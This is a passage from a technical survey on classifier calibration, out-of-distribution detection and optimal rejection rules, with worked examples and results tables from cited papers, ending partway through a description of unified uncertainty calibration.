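Let S be a set of photographs that contains every in-domain input and no screwdrivers. Classifiers A and B output the same probabilities for every photograph in S. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, with confidences between 0.40 and 0.97. Outside S, each classifier gives a fixed answer.

| Classifier | Cow | Camel | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
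| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and whole-vector calibration depend only on inputs in S, so A and B get identical results on every in-domain test, however large. A is more confident on the screwdriver than on any animal, while B is less confident. If low confidence is used to flag novel inputs, the AUROC for detecting screwdrivers is 0 for A and 1 for B.

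The argument still holds for real in-domain data, which have no sharp boundary. Suppose A and B also differ on a region that contains one in 10,000 in-domain photographs. Their ECEs can then differ by at most 0.0002, and a test set of 10,000 photographs would contain about one from that region.

Grefsrud and colleagues give a statistical example of the same problem. After N examples, s of them from class 1, a Bayesian estimate of the probability of class 1 is (s + α) / (N + 2α), where α sets how strongly the estimate leans towards 0.5. With 700 examples out of 1,000, α = 0 gives 0.7 and α = 1 gives 0.6996, and no realistic calibration test could detect the difference. After a single example of class 1, the same two settings give 1 and 0.67. Any positive α biases the estimate, but the bias is negligible when data are plentiful and desirable when they are scarce. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore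 want to discuss in-domain calibration separately from out-of-distribution predictions.

Pearce and colleagues found that confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar objects, but an in-domain calibration test cannot confirm that a particular network has this tendency.

### The cost on the mixture

If a K-class softmax is perfectly calibrated in-domain, there is an exact formula for its ECE on the mixture, counting every out-of-domain prediction as wrong. In each bin, the in-domain inputs contribute nothing to the gap, because their mean confidence equals their accuracy. Each out-of-domain input contributes its whole confidence, because its accuracy is zero. These contributions are all positive, so none of them cancel, and

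ECE on the mixture = π · (mean confidence on out-of-domain inputs)

The result doesn't depend on the bins.

For example, 800 in-domain inputs at a confidence of 0.9 give 720 correct answers. Adding 200 out-of-domain inputs at the same confidence leaves 720 correct answers out of 1,000, so accuracy drops to 72%. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.18, or 0.2 · 0.9. At π = 0.1, the ECE on the mixture would be 0.098 for classifier A and 0.033 for classifier B, although both have an in-domain ECE of zero.

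B's result is the lowest possible for three classes, because the confidence of a K-class softmax cannot fall below 1/K. Such a classifier therefore cannot be calibrated both in-domain and on the mixture if there are any out-of-domain inputs. In the example with 1,000 inputs, raising every confidence from 0.72 to 0.9 would lower the in-domain ECE from 0.18 to zero but raise the ECE on the mixture from zero to 0.18.

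Whether temperature scaling helps on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident before scaling. If it was overconfident, the fitted T is above 1 and lowers every confidence, including those on screwdrivers. Some of the recent models that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident, which leads to a T below 1 and raises confidence instead. For example, T = 0.5 would raise the confidence on the screwdriver with logits of −3, −6 and −7 from 0.94 to 0.997.

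### Confidence far from the training data

Classifier A may look contrived, but some common networks behave like it on extreme inputs. The 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, summarise that result and a later one by Ulmer and Cinà, in which only one input variable grows. The reasoning goes as follows:

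1. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Multiply an input by a growing factor α. Beyond some value of α, the input stays in a single region, where the logit of class k has the form aₖ · α + bₖ.
3. If one class has the largest slope aₖ, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

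With slopes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and no constant terms, the confidence is 0.41 at α = 1, 0.94 at α = 10 and almost 1 at α = 100. Temperature scaling only shifts this rise to larger α. With T = 2, the confidence reaches 0.94 at α = 20 instead of 10.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested this on records from the eICU database of intensive-care patients, with networks that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They created impossible records by multiplying one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000, repeated this with 50 different variables, and averaged the results. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling the impossible records from real ones.

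| Multiplier | Softmax confidence, residual network | Softmax confidence, transformer | Mahalanobis distance, residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| 100 | 30.6 | 56.1 | 91.7 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 71.7 | 93.6 |

The residual network has an in-domain ECE of only 1.8%, but at the largest multiplier it is more confident about the impossible record than about the real patient in roughly 87% of pairs. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network's features, detects the records better as they become more extreme, so the features retain information that the softmax confidence loses. The transformer also does better with larger multipliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to its attention mechanism and activation functions, which are not piecewise linear, so the proof doesn't cover them.

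This theorem concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph of a screwdriver cannot be arbitrarily far away, and the theorem doesn't show that a network will be confident about it.

High confidence can also arise closer to the data and without any ReLUs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two classes that form bell curves on a line. If the curves are centred at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common, the true probability of the right-hand class at position x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). It is 0.5 halfway between the classes, 0.88 at the centre of the right-hand class, and 0.99995 at x = 5, although fewer than one in-domain input in 60,000 lies that far to the right.

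A classifier that reports these probabilities has perfect whole-vector calibration because they are the true ones. Low confidence will make a new class detectable if it appears between the two known ones, but if it appears at x = 5, the classifier will be more confident about it than about a typical member of either known class. Better training on the same two classes would not help, because the classifier already predicts as well as possible which class is more likely.

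### Calibration without separation

The failures so far occurred on out-of-domain inputs, but confidence can be equally useless for rejection on in-domain inputs. Three classifiers, for example, could give the same labels to 1,000 in-domain photographs. Each is right on 490 of 500 easy photographs and 310 of 500 hard ones, so overall accuracy is 80%. They differ only in the confidence they report.

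| Classifier | Confidence on easy photographs | Confidence on hard photographs | ECE | AUROC for finding its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Informative | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Overconfident | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

The constant classifier always reports its average accuracy, so a user who wants to reject half of the photographs has to pick them at random, and 20% of the accepted labels will be wrong. With the informative or the overconfident classifier, the user can reject the less confident half, and only 2% of the accepted labels will be wrong. The overconfident classifier ranks the photographs as well as the informative one, even though it is the only one of the three with a calibration error.

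Zhu and colleagues describe the difference using "grouping loss", which is large when a classifier gives the same confidence to predictions with very different chances of being correct. The constant classifier has no calibration error but a large grouping loss, which corresponds to low resolution in the Brier decomposition.

If the constant classifier also assigns screwdrivers a confidence of 0.80, its AUROC for detecting them is also 0.5. The informative classifier might not do better, because a confidence that separates easy animals from hard ones may not separate animals from tools.

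### What temperature scaling does to the ranking

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap d between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

For any positive T, a larger gap gives higher confidence. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change the order of any two inputs by confidence, or the AUROC for detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs.

With more classes, confidence depends on the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others, and T changes how much each gap matters. Suppose the logits are 5, 4 and −5 for a cow and 1.8, 0 and 0 for another screwdriver.

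| Temperature | Confidence on the cow | Confidence on the screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The screwdriver photograph has the higher confidence at T = 1, and the cow photograph does at T = 2. The cow's largest logit has one other logit close to it and one far below it. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. At very high temperatures, the ranking of the photographs depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average of all the logits, which is larger for the cow. The higher temperature helps here, but it would do harm if the two photographs' logits were swapped.

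A developer fits T to minimise the negative log-likelihood on in-domain data, so the ranking improves only by chance. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on failure prediction, the task of finding a classifier's errors on in-domain inputs. They used three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with standard training as the baseline. Fitting T on validation data lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. Even when they fitted T on the test set, the largest gain was 0.24 points.

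### Experiments on calibration and detection

Methods that calibrate a network during training can change the ranking much more. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods with standard training, using four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaging three runs of each. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower one. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

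The table gives results, in percent, for two of the designs on CIFAR-10. The AUROC measures how well each method detects in-domain errors. The last row shows the paper's own method, which searches for "flat minima", weight settings where small changes hardly affect the loss.

| Training | ECE, ResNet110 | AUROC, ResNet110 | ECE, DenseNet | AUROC, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.14 | 90.76 | 2.96 | 92.87 |
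| Mixup | 2.97 | 86.93 | 1.39 | 91.17 |
| Focal loss | 1.60 | 90.70 | 1.36 | 92.31 |
| Flat minima | 0.50 | 93.76 | 0.52 | 94.92 |

Mixup improved calibration on both networks but made their errors harder to detect. Label smoothing also reduced the ECE of ResNet110, but lowered its AUROC by 8.87 points to 81.89%. Focal loss cut ResNet110's ECE by more than half and lowered its AUROC by only 0.06 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

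These methods probably cause the damage by lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike. During training with mixup and label smoothing, the average confidence on correct predictions fell, and the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped more. A calibrated classifier can still have this overlap. Of its predictions at 0.7 confidence, three in ten must be wrong, whereas an ideal error detector would assign different confidences to right and wrong answers.

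The harm was less consistent on CIFAR-100. The 2023 paper also measures the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Mixup improved this measure on three of the four networks. On two of those three, though, the ranking of inputs by confidence was slightly worse with mixup after correcting for overall accuracy, so the gain came from fewer classification errors, not better confidence.

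All of this evidence concerns in-domain errors, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested detection directly by adding temperature scaling to the softmax baseline, and they state that this raised the AUROC by at most 1% across all their experiments. For their medical and other tabular data, this result was nearly guaranteed, because four of the five datasets have only two classes and temperature scaling could not have changed the AUROC on those. On the eICU records, the ECE of the residual network fell from 1.81% to 1.17%, while the three AUROCs for the impossible records stayed at 47.9%, 30.6% and 13.2%.

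In the paper's own image experiments, which had ten or more classes, temperature scaling changed detection performance by more than the 1% limit, in both directions. On CIFAR-10 images with scaled-up pixel values, it raised the AUROC of a simple ReLU network from 14.3% to 19.3%, still far worse than guessing. On handwritten digits altered to mislead a residual network, it lowered the AUROC from 59.7% to 6.0%.

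*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) reports an experiment with a stronger kind of calibration, which adds a penalty for calibration error to the training loss. The experiment first appeared in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024). It used CIFAR-100 for the in-domain images and TinyImageNet for the out-of-domain ones. The penalty reduced the in-domain ECE by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by 50% for a Bayesian one, which learns a distribution over its weights. The penalty did not improve detection of the out-of-domain images, and for the Bayesian network in particular, a lower ECE often did not bring better detection.

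Huang's measure of detection makes this result more informative than an AUROC would. It is the best possible success rate at guessing an image's source from its confidence, when both sources are equally common:

best success rate = ½ · (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is half the total absolute difference between the distributions of confidence on in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It takes into account every decision rule based on confidence, including one that rejects inputs with unusually high confidence. If TV does not increase, the penalty has not made confidence more informative about whether an input is in-domain, and no later adjustment of the confidences could change that.

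Detection improved greatly only when the network also trained on unlabelled out-of-domain images. Huang added a selector that accepts an input only if the network's confidence is likely to match its accuracy, so it may accept an input with a confidence of 0.5 if such predictions are right half the time. With this selector, the calibration penalty improved accuracy, ECE and detection together, but only when the selector rejected more than half of the in-domain images.

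### When calibration does help

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) argue in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* that proper calibration can help failure detection in certain tasks, contrary to the claim that calibration harms it. They also argue that earlier work paid too little attention to underconfidence. An underconfident classifier sends many correct answers to human experts for checking, and correcting its confidence saves the experts that work.

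Ao and colleagues give each class its own temperature. They measure how much confidence exceeds accuracy for each class, then raise the temperature of overconfident classes and lower that of underconfident ones. On ImageNet, this cut EfficientNet's ECE from 14.5% to 1.4%, while a single temperature only cut it to 14.4%. They report that failure detection also improved.

Using a separate temperature for each class can reorder inputs in ways that a single temperature cannot, and can change the predicted label. If cow has a logit of 2 and a temperature of 1.8, and camel has a logit of 1.6 and a temperature of 1.35, the scaled logits are 1.11 and 1.19, so the label changes from cow to camel. This method can therefore improve the ranking in ways that ordinary temperature scaling cannot, especially if the classifier is systematically too confident about some classes.

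Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. Calibration can make a fixed threshold work better without changing the ranking. Suppose a user applies Chow's rule with a rejection loss of 0.2, which means accepting predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8. The overconfident classifier in the earlier table accepts all 1,000 photographs and mislabels 200 of them, for an average loss of 0.20. The informative classifier accepts only the easy photographs, and its average loss is 0.11. Both have an AUROC of 0.78, so a researcher who measured only AUROC would find no benefit from turning the first into the second.

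The flat-minima results are also evidence against a general conflict between calibration and ranking, since both improved on each network in the table. The 2023 paper notes that a lower ECE need not mean worse failure prediction. The effect on ranking most plausibly depends on how a method lowers the ECE. A method that reduces confidence mainly on wrong answers improves both calibration and ranking, while one that reduces confidence on everything may make the ranking worse.

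One could test this by applying all of these methods to the same networks and reporting the in-domain ECE, the AUROC for errors, the AUROC for out-of-domain inputs, and the loss at a fixed threshold. The comparison would need to account for accuracy separately, because a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, and those are often harder to detect. The out-of-domain results would hold only for the datasets tested, since two classifiers with the same in-domain results can behave as differently as A and B on another unfamiliar object.

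## What a reliable rejection rule needs

For in-domain data, the best rejection rule is Chow's. Let r(x) be the in-domain risk, the chance that the most probable species is wrong if the photograph x is in-domain. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers when r(x) is below λ, the loss for rejecting.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold r(x) is on, so errors in a probability matter only when they move it across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of λ = 0.2, where it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is above 0.88 or above 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, a classifier that is overconfident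 about cows would need a higher threshold for cows. Top-label calibration removes this reason for separate thresholds, because a confidence of 0.8 then means the same chance of being right for every label.

If the probabilities are correct, one can calculate the error rate without labels. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that it follows from how the share of rejected inputs changes with the threshold λ. Suppose that lowering λ from 0.20 to 0.19 rejects another 1% of inputs. Each of these inputs had a risk between 0.19 and 0.20, so the error rate falls by about 0.195 percentage points. Adding up such steps from λ = 0 gives the error rate at any threshold.

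None of this helps with a screwdriver, whose in-domain risk can be close to zero.

### The optimal rule for a mixture

Franc and colleagues extend Chow's rule to the mixture by adding two costs. There are now three, apart from the loss of 1 for naming the wrong species:

- λ is the cost of rejecting an in-domain input, such as the delay before an expert names an animal that the classifier could have named.
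- a is the cost of answering an out-of-domain input. It can be far above 1, for example if the classifier mistakes a new disease for a harmless known one.
- b is the cost of rejecting an out-of-domain input. It may be zero, but not if a person has to look at every rejected input. It must be lower than a.

The best action can be found for each input separately. At a given x, the two actions contribute these amounts to the expected cost:

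answer: (1 − π) · p_in(x) · r(x) + π · p_out(x) · a

reject: (1 − π) · p_in(x) · λ + π · p_out(x) · b

Subtracting π · p_out(x) · b from both and dividing by (1 − π) · p_in(x) shows that the classifier should answer when

r(x) + (a − b) · π / (1 − π) · g(x) < λ

As before, g(x) is the ratio of the out-of-domain density to the in-domain density. If π is zero, the second term disappears and the rule becomes Chow's rule. If the in-domain source never produces x, then g(x) is infinite and the rule rejects x.

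A correct extended posterior, meaning the true probabilities of all K+1 labels, supplies both terms. The factor π / (1 − π) · g(x) is the odds of "unknown", and r(x) follows from dividing the largest species probability by the total for all species. Take a photograph with probabilities of 0.66 for cow, 0.09 for camel and 0.25 for unknown:

r(x) = 1 − 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.12

odds of unknown = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33

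If answering an out-of-domain input costs 1, rejecting it costs 0 and rejecting an in-domain input costs 0.4, the left side is 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.45. This exceeds 0.4, so the rule rejects the photograph, although cow is by far the most probable label. Rejecting has an expected cost of 0.75 · 0.4 = 0.30, which is lower than the 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 for answering "cow".

The decision for the same photograph changes with the costs.

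| λ | a | b | Expected cost of "cow" | Expected cost of rejecting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Reject |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.34 | 0.40 | Reject |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.75 | Answer |

In the second row, every wrong answer costs 1 and every rejection costs 0.4. The optimal rule is then Chow's rule applied to the extended classifier, which names a species if its probability is at least 0.6. Under the costs in the last row, the optimal rule is to report the most probable of the K+1 labels. These costs make rejecting a cow as bad as calling it a camel, which few users would accept.

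No threshold on a single score can reproduce the optimal rule. Under the costs in the first row, the rule would answer a photograph with probabilities of 0.75, 0 and 0.25, which has the same probability of "unknown" as the rejected photograph. It would also answer a photograph with probabilities of 0.66, 0.34 and 0, which has the same confidence as the rejected photograph.

### Bounds in place of costs

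Losses are hard to state when they come in different units, such as an expert's time and harm to a patient, so Franc and colleagues offer two versions that use bounds instead. Both minimise the error rate among accepted in-domain inputs and require the rule to accept at least a given share of in-domain inputs. The first also limits the share of out-of-domain inputs that the rule accepts. The second instead sets a minimum precision (the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain), which requires knowing π.

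In both versions, the optimal rule accepts an input when r(x) + μ · g(x) is below some threshold. The bounds determine μ and the threshold, and the rule may have to decide at random for a few inputs exactly at the threshold. Some combinations of bounds are impossible to meet.

Franc and colleagues illustrate this with artificial one-dimensional data. Three known classes form overlapping bell curves, and the out-of-domain inputs cluster tightly at the centre of the third class. The rule has to accept at least 70% of in-domain inputs and at most 20% of out-of-domain inputs.

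| Score | AUROC for out-of-domain inputs | Error rate among accepted in-domain inputs |
|---|---|---|
| r(x) alone | 0.76 | Cannot meet the bounds |
| g(x) alone | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| r(x) + 0.2 · g(x) | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| r(x) + μ · g(x), with the best μ | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The density ratio alone is the best possible detector of out-of-domain inputs, but it leaves the most errors of the three scores that meet the bounds. A researcher who compared the second and third rows by AUROC would pick the worse rule.

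### What joint calibration guarantees

A real classifier only estimates these probabilities. Suppose it has top-label calibration on the deployed mixture, and a user accepts every species answer with a confidence of at least t. Then at least a fraction t of the accepted answers are right, counting accepted out-of-domain inputs as wrong answers. This is because a fraction p of the answers that name a given species with confidence p are right, and p is at least t for every accepted answer.

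For example, a user with t = 0.8 might accept 300 answers at a confidence of 0.95 and 200 at 0.85. On average, 285 of the first group and 170 of the second are right, or 91% overall. Confidence calibration alone would not guarantee this, as the earlier example with 200 inputs shows.

The guarantee weakens quickly if calibration is only approximate and the rule accepts few inputs. If the top-label error is ε over all inputs and the rule accepts a share A of them, the accuracy of the accepted answers can be as much as ε / A below their mean confidence. For example, an error of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 0.2 when the rule accepts 10% of inputs.

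When every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of λ, top-label calibration with a threshold of t = 1 − λ ensures that accepted answers have an average loss no higher than λ. With other losses, the decision also depends on the probability of "unknown", which top-label calibration does not require to be accurate when the classifier names a species. Whole-vector calibration does require this, so the expected losses calculated from the vector match the average losses on all inputs with that vector. Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss is then at least as good as any other rule that uses only the vector.

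### What it leaves open

Calibration does not determine how many inputs the rule accepts. If a calibrated classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.7, a rule with t = 0.8 rejects every input.

Calibration also doesn't ensure that the rule accepts the right inputs, because it averages over unlike inputs with the same output. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 inputs "cow" with a confidence of 0.7. Half are clear photographs, for which the label is right 99% of the time. The other half includes many objects that are not animals, and the label is right for only 41% of that half. The confidence is calibrated because 700 of the 1,000 labels are right. If every rejection costs 0.2, the rule rejects all 1,000 inputs at a total cost of 200. A rule that could distinguish the two halves would accept the first and reject the second, at a cost of 5 for the errors and 100 for the rejections, or 105 in total.

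*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the corresponding loss "ranking error". It cites evidence that histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, consistently worsens the ranking. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) links ranking to multicalibration, which requires calibration within chosen subgroups. In the example, a classifier calibrated within each half could not give both halves a confidence of 0.7.

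The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the user selects answers by confidence and predicted label alone. If the user instead accepts inputs by a novelty score, the accepted inputs might include only the second half of the "cow" inputs, where answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 41% of the time. The user would then have to check calibration on the accepted inputs, which is called selective calibration. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train a selector and a recalibration method together to achieve it. They point out that selecting inputs this way can reduce accuracy. Among answers with a confidence of 0.7, the selector may reject those that are right 99% of the time and keep those that are right 70% of the time, because the confidence is accurate only for the second group.

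### Combining confidence with a novelty score

A developer who has only an ordinary softmax and a novelty score can still try to imitate the optimal rule. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that the task is to separate right answers from everything else. The score doesn't have to distinguish a misclassified cow from an out-of-domain screwdriver, since the classifier should reject both.

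Many novelty scores do that. Xia and Bouganis trained 50-layer networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested several scores on in-domain errors and on nine out-of-domain datasets. The energy score is a smoothed version of the largest logit. The residual measures how much of the network's feature vector lies outside the directions common in training. A method called ViM combines the residual with the energy score. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

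| Score | In-domain errors against right answers | Out-of-domain inputs against right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| SIRC (confidence and residual) | Above 90.2 | 92.6 |

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues object to treating the two kinds of data separately, because a deployed classifier receives both. One can combine the columns by weighting each by how common that kind of failure is. The network was wrong on 19% of in-domain inputs, so ViM would beat softmax confidence overall only if more than about 58% of all inputs were out-of-domain.

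The last row is Xia and Bouganis's own method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). With confidence c and a familiarity score v(x), here the residual with its sign reversed, it computes

doubt = (1 − c) · (1 + exp(−(v(x) − m) / σ))

and rejects inputs with high doubt. Here σ is the standard deviation of v on in-domain data, and m lies three standard deviations below its mean. For an input with average familiarity, the second factor is 1.05, so the ordering by confidence hardly changes. Six standard deviations below the mean, it is 21. A confidence of 0.98 then counts for no more than a confidence of 0.60 on an input with average familiarity.

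This makes SIRC robust to failures of the familiarity score. When the score doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones, the second factor stays near 1 and the method behaves like plain softmax confidence. But multiplication also limits how much a good familiarity score can help. If the softmax gives a screwdriver a confidence of 0.9999, a factor of 21 raises the doubt only to about 0.002, and the classifier will almost certainly answer. The optimal rule adds its two terms, so a large enough density ratio leads to rejection at any confidence.

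### Plug-in estimators

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same additive rule for a slightly different problem, in which the user limits the total share of inputs rejected. They also show that softmax confidence can perform badly without the second term. Suppose the true probabilities for cow, camel and unknown are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for one photograph, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 for another. A perfect two-class softmax gives cow and camel 0.5 each in both photographs, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

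To fix this, they plug estimates of r(x) and g(x) into the optimal rule. The "black-box" version needs no out-of-domain data. It estimates r(x) from the softmax confidence and g(x) by transforming any existing novelty score. Another version learns g(x) from unlabelled deployment inputs.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the plug-in rule's loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most a constant times the average errors of the two estimates. The second estimate has to approximate the density ratio itself. A novelty score that only ranks inputs well has no natural scale, so adding it to a probability may give it far too much or too little weight.

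Their ImageNet results show both the benefit and the danger. The figures are average penalties over all rejection rates, where accepting an out-of-domain input counts three times as much as predicting the wrong species. Lower is better. The feature norm, a second familiarity score, is the total size of the network's feature values.

| Rule | CelebA (faces) | LSUN (scenes) | Textures | ImageNet-O |
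|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.241 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.178 | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Plug-in with residual | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.252 | 0.378 |
| SIRC with feature norm | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| Plug-in with feature norm | 0.337 | 0.257 | 0.270 | 0.333 |

With the residual, the plug-in rule was the best method on five of the eight datasets tested. With the feature norm, it was worse than softmax confidence on all eight, while SIRC stayed close to softmax confidence. Adding the terms is right in theory, but it makes the rule vulnerable to every fault in the novelty score.

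*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) compares the two combinations using a density ratio learned from an unlabelled mixture. Its measure averages the error rate among accepted in-domain inputs and the share of out-of-domain inputs accepted, across all thresholds. On NINCO, this was 13.6% for softmax confidence alone, 16.7% for the learned ratio alone, 12.7% for SIRC with both and 7.4% for their sum. When existing novelty scores replaced the learned ratio, the best SIRC combination did slightly better than the best sum, at 13.0% against 13.4%. The large gain therefore came from a good estimate of g(x), which the method learned from other images in the same out-of-domain dataset. The paper also shows that the earlier impossibility result for learning from in-domain data alone applies to this kind of rule.

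### Do these scores measure the right thing?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong quantities, so better estimates alone would not fix them. Softmax uncertainty measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the known classes, and feature distance measures how unusual its internal representation of the input is. Neither is the probability that the input came from another source. Learning only to tell the known classes apart also doesn't require a network to represent what makes other objects different.

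Both kinds of score failed in some of their experiments. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, since nothing in training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. Uncertainty scores did no better than chance on images of striped textures. They were also poor at distinguishing new classes from ImageNet photographs of several objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6, because the network was uncertain about those photographs too.

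Detection of unknown classes improved only slowly as networks got larger. To approximate the best possible feature-based detector, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown classes. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC stayed below 95% on a difficult dataset. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this isn't a strict limit, but ordinary detectors don't have access to examples from the unknown classes.

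A perfect model of the in-domain density would not solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, in-domain inputs are normally distributed around 0 and out-of-domain inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points −2 and 2 have the same in-domain density, so they look equally novel, but the density ratio g(x) is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. Ranking inputs by the true in-domain density gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking by the density ratio gives 0.92.

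Xia and Bouganis's argument is a partial reply. A rejection rule should respond to uncertainty about the species, so a score that mixes this uncertainty with novelty can still lower the total loss. For example, 1,000 inputs with π = 0.1 contain 900 animals and 100 other objects, and a classifier might be wrong on 180 of the animals. Wrong answers of either kind have a loss of 1, rejecting an animal has a loss of 0.4, and rejecting another object has no loss. A confidence threshold might reject 40 of the other objects and 200 animals, 120 of which the classifier would have got wrong.

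| Rule | Wrong species accepted | Other objects accepted | Animals rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 180 | 100 | 0 | 280 |
| Reject low confidence | 60 | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Reject with a perfect novelty detector | 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Use both | 60 | 0 | 200 | 140 |

The confidence threshold is a poor novelty detector, since it misses most of the objects and five in six of the inputs it rejects are animals. It still removes more than half of the avoidable loss. Li and colleagues also tested the sum of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence and found no consistent improvement, but they evaluated only how well it detects out-of-domain inputs, which does not measure its benefit for in-domain errors.

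The reply doesn't cover all their cases. A photograph with several objects can make the softmax uncertain even though any of the likely labels would be correct, so rejecting it wastes a correct answer. More seriously, the reply doesn't help with the 60 objects that received a confident species name. Catching those requires better information about g(x). A useful threshold also doesn't provide a probability of "unknown". In the example, 40 of the 240 rejected inputs are out-of-domain, so a classifier that reported "unknown" with a confidence of 1 for every rejected input would be right only 17% of the time.

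## From a rejection threshold to a probability for the unknown class

A developer who wants K+1 probabilities usually already has an ordinary softmax and a novelty score. The simplest way to combine them is with a threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz replace the threshold with an extra logit, so that "unknown" can receive a probability between 0 and 1.

### Reject-or-classify, step by step

The usual recipe needs only held-out in-domain data:

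1. Fit a temperature T on the held-out photographs and divide every logit by it.
2. Compute the novelty score u(x) of each held-out photograph.
3. Set the threshold θ at the 95th percentile of these scores, so that 5% of the held-out photographs lie above it.
4. For a new input, report "unknown" with certainty if u(x) is at least θ. Otherwise, report the softmax and give "unknown" a probability of 0.

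If p₁ to p_K are the softmax probabilities after temperature scaling, the K+1 outputs are

(p₁, …, p_K, 0) if u(x) < θ

(0, …, 0, 1) if u(x) ≥ θ

The last entry is always 0 or 1, so it can be calibrated as a yes/no event only if the threshold separates in-domain from out-of-domain inputs perfectly.

The negative log-likelihood measures the penalty for this certainty. Suppose there are two species, cow and camel, and a photograph has scaled logits of 2 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The table shows the loss for each possible true label.

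| Output (cow, camel, unknown) | True label cow | True label camel | True label unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts: (0.88, 0.12, 0) | 0.13 | 2.13 | Infinite |
| Rejects: (0, 0, 1) | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |

Accepting a single screwdriver or rejecting a single cow gives an infinite loss, which makes the average over the whole test set infinite. Step 3 makes wrong rejections almost certain, because it sets the threshold to reject 5% of in-domain inputs. A good novelty score and a useless one then both get an infinite average loss.

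Some software avoids the problem by replacing every zero with a tiny number. If that number is 10⁻⁶, each of these mistakes has a loss of 13.8, and the rejected 5% of in-domain inputs add 0.69 to the in-domain average. With 10⁻¹², they add twice as much, so the result depends mostly on which number the developer chose.

### An extra logit in place of the threshold

Unified uncertainty calibration (U2C) begins with the same temperature, scores and threshold. It then proceeds as follows:

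1. Relabel the 5% of held-out photographs with the highest novelty scores as "unknown", whatever they show.
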